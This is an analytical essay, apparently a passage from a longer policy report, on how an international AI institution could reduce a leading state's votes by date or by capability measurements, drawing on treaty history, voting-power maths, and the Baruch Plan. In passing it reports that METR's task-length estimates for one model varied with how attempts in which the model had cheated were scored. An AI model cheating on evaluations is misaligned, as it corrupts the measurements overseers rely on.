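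The American government did not regard New START's expiry as a loss. RFE/RL reported that Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said the next day that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026". He was referring to China, which New START had never limited. When a treaty lapses by default, a government that wants more freedom to build can get it by letting the date pass, without breaking a promise or winning a vote.

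### Koremenos on why states choose short terms

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos has spent two decades studying why states put end dates in treaties. She argues that states often do not know who will gain most from an agreement. They may refuse to sign a permanent one in case it works out badly for them, or sign it and later break it. A fixed term limits how much any of them can lose.

Suppose two states share 100 units a year from an agreement, 50 each at first, and either could get 30 on its own. Conditions might shift the split by up to five units a year. In the worst case, one state is down to 30 after four years, and beyond that point it would do better to leave. A four-year term ends before either has reason to break the agreement, and they can then reset the split. If the split can shift by only one unit a year, the same agreement is safe for 20 years. (The numbers are an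 illustration, not taken from Koremenos.)

In her formal model, from *Loosening the ties that bind* (2001), the parties learn from experience how an agreement divides the gains. The more uncertain they are at the start, the more likely they are to limit its duration and plan to renegotiate. Noise makes renegotiation less attractive, because a state that has had two bad years may not be able to tell whether the terms are unfair or it was unlucky. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) adds that states use fixed terms more when they dislike risk and less when such terms are costly.

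To test these ideas, Koremenos and her assistants took a random sample of agreements registered with the United Nations on economics, the environment, human rights and security. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019) describes a version of the sample with 234 agreements from 1925 to 2004. One set of coders judged what problem each agreement addressed and how uncertain its effects were. A separate set recorded its provisions, so that knowing an agreement's duration could not influence judgements of its uncertainty.

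Most agreements in the sample have a fixed term. Over 80% of economic agreements have one, compared with just over half of environmental ones, according to Koremenos's book *The Continent of International Law*. About 60% of all the agreements involved high uncertainty about future conditions, and these were more likely than the rest to have a fixed term.

The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 is the closest case to a declining vote. It gave each exporting country a quota, which also determined its votes. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while fast-growing African producers wanted room to increase theirs. The two sides could agree on quotas because the agreement would last only a few years. They changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and over that time Brazil's share of the total fell from 39.2% to 30.8%.

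Brazil thus accepted a smaller share three times, under an agreement that would end if the members could not renew it. As the largest exporter, it probably had the most to lose from a collapse in the coffee price, so it could not comfortably wait for the others to give in. The decline was also modest, at about eight points in 21 years.

Fixed terms may also help states reach a deal sooner. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements without a fixed term took twice as long to negotiate as those with one. This fits the idea that states bargain harder over terms that will bind them for longer, though they may also choose permanent agreements for subjects that are harder to settle.

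This research explains why states choose end dates better than it explains what they do when those dates arrive. The data come from treaty texts, so they record what states promised, and the sample contains only negotiations that succeeded. The method may also overstate how common fixed terms are. A renegotiated agreement counts as a new one, according to Koremenos's (2009) working paper on the project, so an arrangement that members renegotiate every few years has several chances to enter the sample.

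Few of the 142 agreements that the working paper analyses look like a bargain with a leading AI state. About 21% gave members unequal procedural rights, such as votes, and only 2%, or about three agreements, were very unequal. The theory also leaves out earlier agreements between the same states, according to *Design in Context* (2014), by Copelovitch and Putnam. Russia and the United States already had decades of arms control agreements when they wrote New START, but the members of an AI institution would have no earlier treaty of the kind to copy.

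### Who could afford to wait

| Treaty | What fell due | What happened if nobody acted | Who could wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panama Canal | Handover in 1999 | Panama took control | Panama |
| Coffee agreement | New quotas from 1968 | The agreement ended | Probably none of the large exporters |
| NPT | Choice of a new term in 1995 | Unclear | Neither side, with confidence |
| UN Charter | Vote on a conference in 1955 | The veto continued | The permanent members |
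| New START | Expiry in 2026 | All limits ended | Whoever wanted to build more |

The strong state gave up its position in the first two cases. The United States would have had to break the treaty to stay in Panama, whereas the permanent members of the UN Security Council would have lost their privileges only if they had ratified an amendment to the Charter. The coffee agreement shows that a leader may also make concessions when it has to renegotiate, as long as having no agreement would hurt it. Forethought's 2045 deadline looks more like the Charter's Article 109 than like the canal treaty, because it sets a date for talks and not for a transfer of power.

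Panama also received much more than a change in votes. By the treaty's last day, it already held the administrator's job, ran the police and courts, and had a trained workforce. The Americans had little left to withhold, and the canal had always been on Panamanian soil.

A leading AI state would have most of its data centres on its own soil, so it could lose votes on schedule and still keep the machines. To copy the canal treaty, an AI agreement would need dates for moving chips, model weights (or the keys to them) and technical staff, and most of these moves would have to happen before the votes change. Forethought's plan would put some computing power abroad, which partly meets this need, but it has no schedule for moving more.

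Five cases are too few to show that the default rule decided the outcome, and the promise to hand over the Panama Canal was unusually easy to keep. Panama was a small country that could not threaten the United States. The canal had also lost much of its military importance by 1999, partly because the largest American warships no longer fit through the locks. By contrast, a share in AGI might well be worth more at the handover than at the signing, and the state with the best claim to it could be a rival.

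## Should votes fall by date or as AI capabilities spread?

The United States handed over the Panama Canal on a date set in advance, while INTELSAT recalculated votes every year from members' use of its satellites. An AI institution could use either method. A date is simple, but nobody knows how long the American lead in AI will last. The institution could instead tie votes to a measure of that lead, so that the leader's votes fell as other states caught up. However, power would then depend on the measurement, and the leader can influence most of the things an institution might measure.

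### What a date can and cannot do

If votes fall on set dates, members do not have to measure how far AI capabilities have spread. No member can change the schedule by hiding evidence or disputing a test result, and the leader cannot keep its votes longer by holding its rivals back.

The main weakness of cutting votes on a fixed date is that AI changes quickly. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate it would rise 70 points in five years, nearly twice the gap between the scores of OpenAI's GPT-4 (released in March 2023) and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (June 2026). A leading state with a majority of votes for a first five-year term could therefore control the institution through most of the changes that matter. If other states caught up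 in the first year, it would still keep its extra votes for another four years.

A known date also gives the leader a reason to settle important matters, such as who builds the next system or how widely to release the current one, before it loses its veto. The treaty could limit this by requiring broader support for decisions that are hard to reverse. Reducing the leader's votes in smaller steps would help less than one might expect, because its power over decisions would not fall in proportion to its votes.

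### Power falls in steps

Suppose an institution has a leader and three partners, the partners share the remaining votes equally, and a decision needs at least two-thirds of the votes. The Banzhaf index measures a member's power by how often its votes are decisive. A member is decisive in a winning group if the group would fall short of two-thirds without it. The member's index is its share of all such cases, counted across every possible winning group.

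If the leader has 40% of the votes and each partner has 20%, the leader can win with any two partners or with all three. It is decisive in all four of these groups, because the three partners together have only 60%. Each partner is decisive in two of them. That makes ten decisive cases, so the leader's index is 4/10, or 40%, and each partner's is 2/10, or 20%.

If the leader's share falls to 30% and each partner's rises to 23.3%, the partners together have 70% and can win without the leader. Any three members can pass a decision and no two can, so each of the four is decisive in three cases out of 12 and has an index of 25%. The leader still has the most votes but no more power than any partner.

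| Leader's share of the votes | Leader's index | Each partner's index |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds or more | 100% | 0% |
| From 50% to just under two-thirds | 70% | 10% |
| Above one-third but below 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Above zero, up to one-third | 25% | 25% |

The leader has the same power with 49% of the votes as with 34%. Its power drops at one-third, where it loses its blocking share, and falls no further below that. Even with 1% of the votes, its power index would be 25%, because two partners with 33% each would still need a third member. Under a schedule of 60%, 45% and 30%, the leader loses 15 points of the vote at each step, but its index falls from 70% to 40% and then to 25%.

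The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely. In practice, allies tend to vote together, so a leader with one loyal partner could still block decisions after losing its own veto. If the partners had unequal shares, some of the steps would occur at different points, but the leader would still lose its veto at one-third.

Measurement errors therefore matter little when the leader has about 42% of the votes, but at about 33%, close to the threshold, a correction of one percentage point could end the veto. Both sides would then have reason to fight over the correction.

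### How many months ahead?

The obvious measure is the gap between the best systems of different states, which Epoch AI estimates in months. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model's score to date and finds how long ago the leading American model last scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

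Applied to Epoch's later table of scores, the same method gives very different gaps for two consecutive days in July 2026. On 15 July, China's best model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, and the gap was 7.1 months. The next day, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which reduced the gap to 4.4 months.

As an illustration, suppose a treaty gave the leader 20% of the votes plus three percentage points for each month of its lead. The estimates in the table come from real tests. Those for DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, are from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026).

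| Estimate of the American lead in 2026 | Months | Leader's votes | Veto under a two-thirds rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's scores, 15 July | 7.1 | 41% | Yes |
| Epoch's scores, 16 July | 4.4 | 33.1% | No |
| The same, with Kimi K3 at the low end of its range | 5.3 | 36% | Yes |
| CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | 44% | Yes |
| DeepSeek's own choice of tests | 2 | 26% | No |

One company's release of Kimi K3 would have immediately ended the American veto. It is unclear whether it should have, because Epoch gives the model's score a 90% range of about five points. At the bottom of that range the United States would keep its veto, and at the top its lead would be only 2.8 months.

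The measured gap also depends on details of the method. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 1.05 points below GPT-5 Pro on Epoch's index, just outside the one-point margin, which puts it 6.5 months behind the American frontier at release. If it had scored 0.05 points more, the gap would have been 5.2 months. In a separate comparison of downloadable and closed models, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in early 2026. That rises to six months if a model must outscore an older rival to count as having caught up. Most leading Chinese models are downloadable, so this gap resembles the national one.

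Sources disagree on whether the United States has led continuously since 2023. According to Epoch, every model at the frontier between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American. But Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, quoted in Business Today (2026), found that American and Chinese models had "traded the lead multiple times since early 2025" and that the best American model was only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. Stanford used Arena scores, which measure models' relative performance, according to Rogelberg (2026) in Fortune.

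Estimates of the gap have kept changing since. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate fell from 9% in May to 6% in June. After Kimi K3 was released, the newsletter Interconnects put the gap at three to five months, while an American Enterprise Institute fellow declared that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a record low of around 3%. But in late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models might trail by up to nine months. Some of these estimates are percentage gaps on a test and others are delays in months, so the drafters of a treaty would have to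 choose one measure.

### Who tests, and what they can see

CAISI belongs to the leading state's government, and China Daily to the challenger's. Neither could be a neutral judge, even if it reported its figures honestly. CAISI took some sensible precautions, such as fixing its list of tests before seeing the results and including two that developers could not have trained on. DeepSeek V4 Pro did much worse on some of these tests, completing 44% of a private software exercise against 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although the two were almost level on mathematics. An AI institution would need its own testers and a supply of private tests, which it would have to replace as models improved.

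Developers can tune their models to public tests. Epoch notes that downloadable models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder on the public ones. If votes depended on the gap between US and Chinese scores, both countries would have an extra reason to encourage this tuning.

A state can also leave its best system out of the comparison. Epoch warns that leading closed laboratories do not always release their most capable models, so public scores may understate the lead. If a rule gave the leader votes for being ahead, the leader would have reason to let testers see its best system. But if the institution also used the scores to decide which models to restrict, developers would have reason to make their models look weaker, and the testers might not be able to tell.

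The members would also have to agree on which abilities count. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found a large gap in hacking between Kimi K3 and the best American models, just after Kimi K3 had narrowed the gap in general capabilities. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. When tested on exploiting software flaws to take control of a program, Kimi K3 succeeded in none of 41 cases, and the best models in about 20. The testers called these results preliminary, and their overall cyber score for Kimi K3 rests on a single benchmark. A leader that wanted to keep its votes would argue for counting the abilities in which it was furthest ahead.

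### Paying the leader to stay ahead

If the leading state's votes depend on its lead in AI, it can protect them by improving its own systems faster or by slowing everyone else's progress. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and its companies try to prevent distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work closely. Under the invented rule above, cutting China off completely would raise the leader's share of votes from about 40% to 60%. If the leader had three equal partners, its Banzhaf index would rise from 40% to 70%. No government could cut a rival off completely, but each month added to the lead would raise the leader's share of votes by three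 percentage points.

The United States already has strong reasons to restrict China's progress, so extra votes might change its policy only a little. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody had a clear answer, and that the implicit one seemed to be "the larger, the better". A voting rule that rewarded the lead would make it even harder to decide that the lead was large enough.

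Reducing votes as AI capabilities spread would also penalise caution. Suppose American laboratories held back new models for six months of safety testing. Their lead on public scores would shrink at first, and the United States would lose votes even if its real lead had not changed. ChinaTalk argues that such delays would probably preserve the true gap, because Chinese laboratories would have fewer new models to learn from. A treaty could avoid this penalty only by letting its testers examine unreleased models, which companies guard closely.

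The members could reverse the formula and give the leader more votes the faster other states caught up. This would reward sharing, but it would also encourage the leader to spread abilities that members may want to contain, such as hacking. The leader would also have the most votes when other states were catching up fastest, which is when its claim to extra votes would be weakest.

### Counting chips

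A second possible measure is each state's share of the world's AI computing power. Published estimates vary widely, even though chips are physical objects in large buildings and seem easier to count than abilities. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts American computing power at roughly 16 times China's. The anonymous website *US vs China* gives the equivalent of 850,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) for the United States and 110,000 for China, a ratio of less than eight to one. Those figures come from a March 2025 Epoch dataset that covers about 10–20% of the world's total, so the ratio may depend more on which clusters Epoch could find than on how much computing power each country has.

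If the United States and China alone divided the votes by computing power, the United States would have 89% on the lower estimate and 94% on the higher one. On the higher estimate, China would need to increase its computing power about eightfold relative to the United States to bring the American share down to two-thirds. Yet Chinese models are only months behind American ones, so computing power is a poor measure of how far capabilities have spread, and a leading state would be very happy to have votes depend on it.

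A count of chips also needs a rule about ownership. A data centre in one country may belong to a company from a second and train models for a third. ChinaTalk mentions smuggling as a way for Chinese companies to get American chips, and those chips would not appear in any export record. China could gain votes by declaring them but might then lose its supply.

The leader could raise its share by building more data centres or by selling fewer chips abroad. Selling fewer chips is cheaper, and the United States already has the laws to do it. A treaty could weaken this incentive by counting only the chips that members contribute to a joint project. Votes would then depend on contributions, much as they depend on equity in Forethought's plan, but a rich leader could buy a lasting majority.

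### Counting use

INTELSAT's satellite bills gave it a good record of use. A joint AI project could bill members for the work its models did for their companies and governments, and base their votes on the bills. Members would have less to argue about than with an index of capabilities. A member could still buy votes by giving the models pointless tasks, even around the clock with AI agents, but it would have to pay for them.

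A vote share based on use would not necessarily fall as AI spreads. If the leader's companies adopted AI faster than everyone else's, the leader's bills would grow faster, and so would its votes. INTELSAT dealt with the same problem by capping any member's votes at 40%.

Counting use outside the project is much harder. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to 80,000 Hours. If votes were proportional to these companies' revenue, the United States would get 91% of the two countries' total. The gap in users is smaller. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million monthly users, and ChatGPT has more than twice as many weekly users, so a rough count of those two services would give the United States just over two-thirds.

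Price differences also distort the comparison. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) describes a test of several models building the same website for an imaginary coffee shop. The work cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5, $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max. A measure based on spending would count the American model's work 12 times as heavily as Alibaba's.

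Some AI use produces no bill from the developer. El Financiero reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase run Chinese models on local servers. The developer may not know how much work a model run this way does. Another American company, Polsia, cut its monthly AI costs from $1 million to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a Chinese model. Measured by spending, its AI use would have fallen by 90% even if the company was using AI as much as before.

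A rule based on worldwide use would at least reward the leader for selling its systems to other countries, but it would also reward the leader for keeping foreign models out of its own market. El Financiero reports that the Trump administration might ban Chinese models, a step that would probably be unpopular with the American companies that rely on them. Under such a rule, the ban would increase American voting power.

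### Asking a panel

Members could give the decision to a panel of experts, as Forethought would do for the arrival of AGI. The panel could weigh evidence that no formula covers, such as confidential reports and the performance of an unreleased model. It could also ignore a test once developers had learned to pass it, and notice when an otherwise weak system produced a single strong result.

But experts need evidence, and one scoring decision can change what the evidence shows. METR, which tests AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its 2026 estimates for one model ran from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated. If a treaty reduced the leader's votes once AI could do a month of skilled work, or about 160 hours, the scoring rule would determine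 whether this model had reached the threshold.

METR was open about the problem, and the range is useful for research. But on a panel deciding whether a government should lose its veto, each side would defend the figure that suited it. The leading state would want a late certificate, and it would be well placed to argue for one because many experts in advanced AI work for its companies or depend on them for access.

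If votes fall only when the panel issues a certificate, the leader keeps its votes whenever the panel is divided. The treaty could instead reduce the leader's votes on a set date unless the panel found, by a large majority, that the threshold was still far away. The leader would then lose votes if the panel was unsure or divided, though there would still be an incentive to capture the panel.

### When founders' extra votes expire

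Companies have tried both kinds of trigger. Some give their founders shares with extra votes, often ten per share, and sell the public shares with one vote each. The charter may end the founders' privilege after a set number of years or when their ownership falls below a set level.

*The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2018) compared American companies with two classes of shares to similar companies with one. Investors valued the two-class companies more highly at first, but on average this premium disappeared within six to nine years of the companies going public. This fits the idea that a founder's control is most useful early on.

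In *Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2018), Robert Jackson, then a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, examined companies that had gone public with two classes of shares over the previous 15 years. Nearly half gave insiders extra votes permanently. Seven or more years after going public, these companies traded at a significant discount to those whose extra votes were due to expire. But the companies had chosen their own rules, and founders who accept an end date may differ in other ways from those who refuse one.

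A trigger based on ownership can be very weak. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all others carry one, a founder who owns 10% of the company has 52.6% of the votes. A rule that ends the privilege below 10% therefore lets the founder keep a majority until the stake falls below that level. In *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (2019), Bebchuk and Kastiel studied companies' governance documents and found that a substantial majority of the companies allowed the controller to keep control with less than 10% of the equity. The founder also influences when the trigger takes effect by deciding when to sell. A leading AI state has less control over the spread of AI capabilities than a founder has over a block of shares, but it has a similar incentive to delay the trigger.

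Fisch and Davidoff Solomon defend triggers based on events in *The Problem of Sunsets* (2019). They argue that a fixed date is arbitrary, because founders remain useful for different lengths of time, and that an approaching date can distort a founder's decisions. The same objections apply to a dated reduction in a state's votes.

These studies support ending special votes eventually, but they do not show that dates work better than measurements in an international institution. Investors can judge a company's success by its share price, but states have no such common measure. Courts can enforce a company's charter against its founder. An unhappy founder cannot leave with the company's factories, whereas a leading state could withdraw with its laboratories and most of its chips.

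### A dated ceiling that can only come down

The members could combine the two triggers. A date would set the most votes that the leader could have, and a measurement could reduce its share sooner but never increase it. If *C* is the ceiling for a given year, *M* is the share that the measurement gives, and *P* is the leader's share in the previous year, its new share is

*s* = the smallest of *C*, *M* and *P*

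Suppose the ceiling is 60% for five years, 45% for the next five and 30% after that. The measured share is again 20% plus three percentage points for each month of the lead, but the lead is now averaged over the year.

| Year | Average lead | Ceiling | Measured share | Leader's votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 months | 60% | 62% | 60% |
| 3 | 7 months | 60% | 41% | 41% |
| 4 | 12 months | 60% | 56% | 41% |
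| 6 | 12 months | 45% | 56% | 41% |
| 11 | 12 months | 30% | 56% | 30% |

In year 3 other states have nearly caught up, and the leader loses its majority three years early. In year 4 its lead grows again, perhaps because of tighter export controls, but it does not recover any votes. In year 11 the ceiling ends the leader's veto even though the leader is still a year ahead. If the lead had averaged four months in year 7, the measured share would have been 32%, and the veto would have ended four years sooner.

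The leader could still put off the early reductions by slowing diffusion to keep a larger lead, but only until the next date. After year 11, holding others back would protect its votes only if its lead was about to fall below 3.3 months. With three equal partners, even falling below that threshold would not change its Banzhaf index.

Because the leader's share can't recover, one freak result could permanently reduce its votes. Averaging the lead over the year reduces this risk. If the lead was 7.1 months for half the year and 4.4 for the other half, as it was before and after Kimi K3's release, the leader would have 37% of the votes and keep its veto. The members could also require two independent testers to agree before any early reduction. These precautions would delay some justified reductions, but only until the next scheduled date.

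If the testers disagreed or their tests became obsolete, the ceiling would apply by default. This default is reasonable when nobody is at fault, but the leader could exploit it by refusing to submit its models. The treaty could discourage this by making the next ceiling take effect earlier whenever the leader withheld evidence.

The ceilings on the leader's vote share need to fall below the thresholds at which its voting power changes. A final ceiling of 34% is only one point higher than 33%, but under a two-thirds rule it would leave the leader with a permanent veto.

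## Would rivals believe the promise?

A treaty can set clear ceilings on the leader's votes and still fail to attract a rival, because the rival has to judge whether the leader will respect those ceilings years later. No court or police force can make a powerful state give up votes. If the leader is still ahead when a reduction falls due, it can refuse to carry out decisions it loses, press the other members to rewrite the schedule in return for money or access to its models, or leave and take its laboratories with it.

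Political scientists call this a commitment problem. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) includes it among its explanations for war. Because war is costly, there should nearly always be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. But they may fail to agree on one if both can see that one side will later have a reason to break it.

In Fearon's model, two states divide something of value, such as territory, in every period. The rising state proposes a division each time, and the declining state either accepts it or goes to war. The rising state's chance of winning a war is *p*₁ now and will be *p*₂, which is higher, from the next period on. It would like to promise that it will stay modest once it is stronger. But when the time comes it can demand more, and the declining state will give way because it would now do worse in a war. The most that the rising state can offer in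 advance is everything in the first period. This is too little, and the declining state attacks immediately, if

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

Here *c* is what a war would cost the declining state, and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the states value the next period compared with the present one.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind several kinds of war that scholars usually treat separately. In his version, fighting destroys a fraction *d* of everything at stake. If the states care enough about the future, the declining state prefers to fight when

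Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

where Δ is the increase in its rival's chance of winning. If war would destroy a tenth of the stakes, an increase of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If it would destroy a fifth, the increase has to exceed 25 points, and if it would destroy half, no increase is large enough. A war between nuclear powers could easily destroy more than half, so the model does not predict that China would attack American data centres. But a state that distrusts the leader can also stay out of the institution, speed up its own AI programme or steal model weights, all of which cost far less than a war.

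In these models, the distrust arises because the situation gives one side a reason to break its word, even though nobody has bad intentions or misunderstands anyone else. Fearon adds that the declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack.

INTELSAT's members faced an easier version of this problem, because they expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. If AI progress widens the leading state's advantage, that state will have to keep its promise when it is strongest and has least to fear from breaking it.

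Joining can also weaken a rival. Fearon gives the example of Finland, which refused to give Stalin some tiny islands near Leningrad in 1939, largely because it thought he would use them to press for more. The two countries then fought a war that both had wanted to avoid. Members of Forethought's proposed project would agree not to train frontier models outside it without permission, so a state with a strong AI industry would give up its best means of protest before it knew whether the leader would keep its promise.

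### What the promise is worth

A simple formula shows how much a rival could gain from a promised reduction. (The formula and its numbers are an illustration, not taken from Fearon or Powell.) Let *k* be the part of the lasting stakes that the members settle before the leader's votes fall, and *h* the chance that the leader keeps its promise. Let *a*₁ be the leader's influence before the reduction and *a*₂ its influence afterwards. Compared with an institution in which the leader's influence never falls, the rival gains

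(1 − *k*) × *h* × (*a*₁ − *a*₂)

Suppose the leader has an even chance of keeping its promise, which would cut its influence from 0.7 to 0.4. If the members settle 30% of the stakes early, 70% remain, and the expected gain is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.105. If they settle 90% early, the expected gain is 0.015.

| Case | *k* | *h* | *a*₂ | Rival's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few stakes settled early | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.105 |
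| Most stakes settled early | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.015 |
| The same, with a promise certain to hold | 0.9 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.030 |
| The same, with the leader giving up all influence | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.070 |
| Few stakes settled early, but the leader keeps most of its influence | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.035 |

A completely reliable promise to give up all influence when only 10% of the stakes remain is worth less to a rival than a 50% chance of a modest reduction when 70% remain. A rival should therefore care at least as much about the timing of the reduction as about its size.

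If the members settled a tenth of the remaining stakes each year, 59% would be left after five years and 35% after ten. Bringing a reduction forward from year ten to year five would therefore raise its value by about 70%. If they settled half of the remaining stakes each year, only 3% would be left after five years, and a schedule beginning then would be almost worthless.

The formula treats *k* and *h* as separate, but the same events could affect both. A leader that pulls far ahead can settle more of the stakes early and has less reason to keep its promise about the rest.

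### How much could be settled early

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the first project to build AGI would have to decide what goals and rules to give it. By default, the project's governing board could change those rules and would have the final say where they were unclear. If AGI soon led to superintelligence, the board would control systems that might automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very quickly and disarm other powers without bloodshed. The board might also stop anyone else from building superintelligence and claim the resources of space. Forethought calls this speculative and says it depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts and how much the project can do without outside help.

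In that case, *k* would be close to one, and the chance that the leader kept its promise would depend almost entirely on its goodwill. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a LessWrong post that applies Fearon's argument to AI, estimates the chance that a country developing superintelligence alone would gain a decisive advantage over all others at more than 50%, but gives no calculation for this figure. States that break treaties normally lose trade and military cooperation, but nobody could impose such penalties on a country with that much power.

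If change were slower, which Forethought also considers possible, a state that gained votes in year five would still have plenty to vote on. Power stations, factories and robots take years to build, no matter what an AI system can design. Developers also replace their models often, so the members could reverse many of their decisions about one model when they approved the next. They would also divide profits and access every year.

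Rapid progress does not by itself make *k* high. AI has improved quickly since 2023, but Epoch AI's estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models have fluctuated without growing steadily. This is some evidence for the slower case, but during this period Chinese developers could study American models soon after their release. If the leader used its best models privately to do AI research, its rivals would have less to learn from, and the past record would be a poor guide.

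A rival has to decide whether to join before it knows which case it is in. If it thought the table's first two cases equally likely, it would value the promise at 0.06, nearly all of it from the slower case. Governments that expect an intelligence explosion should therefore put little trust in any schedule that starts after AGI.

### The Baruch Plan of 1946

The closest precedent for a leader's promise to give up its advantage in stages is an American plan for controlling atomic energy. In January 1946 the United Nations created a commission to find ways to keep the technology peaceful. Only the United States had atomic bombs, and by the middle of that year it had about half a dozen. On 14 June the American representative, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented the plan to the commission.

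Baruch wanted an international authority to own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, and to inspect and license the rest. In his speech, which appears in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed that the United States stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over all its knowledge of how to produce atomic energy, but only after the authority was working and the members had agreed on punishments for violations. The charter would set out the stages or a method for moving between them. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains that the United States would take each step in reducing its stockpile only after the corresponding stage of international control was in place.

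Baruch's plan built on an earlier American report, which set the order of the handover. In *A forerunner of the NPT?*, Goldschmidt, a scientific adviser to the French delegation, lists the steps. The United States would hand over its technical knowledge, then its nuclear plants, then its nuclear material, and finally its weapons laboratories and finished bombs. This could have taken years. The authority's first job would be to survey the world's uranium, so foreign staff would enter the Soviet Union long before the Americans gave up their last bomb.

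The Soviet government kept the locations of its factories and military sites secret to protect them from atomic attack. If it had let inspectors in and the United States had then stopped halfway, it could not have made those locations secret again. It would have taken an irreversible step early in return for an American step due at the end.

Baruch also wanted to stop the permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing the punishment of violators. The United States and the Soviet Union would both lose this right, but only Poland supported the Soviet Union in the 12-member commission, and the other nine members leaned towards the Americans. Without vetoes, the United States could therefore expect to do well and the Soviet Union to lose.

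Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons by treaty and destroy all existing bombs within three months of its ratification. Within six months of ratification, each government would pass its own laws against violations, but no international inspectors would check compliance. In Goldschmidt's view, this amounted to American disarmament with nothing in return.

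Neither side gave way. TIME's *Atomic Age* reported that Baruch treated any suggested change as an outrage, and that when Gromyko asked for time to consider a report that included the plan, Baruch gave him three days to agree. Kihss's *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (1946) reported that the commission adopted the report on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council. The Department of Energy's *International Control* describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947.

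In June 1947 Gromyko expanded his offer to let international inspectors visit mines and nuclear plants periodically and make special investigations if they suspected a violation. However, he still insisted that the ban on atomic weapons take effect before the treaty on inspection. The commission rejected this plan by nine votes to two in April 1948, the year before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. Goldschmidt helped write the case against the plan and later wondered whether he and his colleagues had missed a unique chance to open the Soviet Union to inspection.

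A better order of steps might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on documents from his personal archive. His foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. But Gromyko wrote some forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up on his own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, report that by mid-1946 the American administration had also lost whatever hope it had. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes to explain it.

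The plan concerned control of a technology, not a schedule of votes, and Zaidi and Dafoe list many ways in which AI differs from nuclear technology. Governments owned the nuclear technology of the 1940s, while private companies develop most AI. A state's nuclear activities are also easier to verify than its work on AI. And once a state can retaliate after a nuclear attack, further bombs add little, whereas there is no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful. These differences would all make a staged handover harder today. But AI already has great commercial value, so a leader could offer its rivals large benefits at the first stage.

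### Decisions that nobody can take back

Rivals could doubt the value of new votes even if they were sure of getting them. Before they gained those votes, the leader might have released a model's weights, which nobody could recall, or built a model that served its own government above all others. It might also have used its lead to shut down every competing project. A later majority might be unable to reverse these decisions.

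The remedy is to limit such decisions from the first day, when the leader still has most of the votes. The treaty could require very broad support for them or postpone them until after the reductions. It could also put a sunset clause on the decisions themselves. For example, the rules governing a model's behaviour might lapse after two years unless the members renewed them under the new voting shares. If measures like these cut *k* from 0.9 to 0.5 in the example above, the rival's gain would rise fivefold, from 0.015 to 0.075, even if the leader became no more trustworthy.

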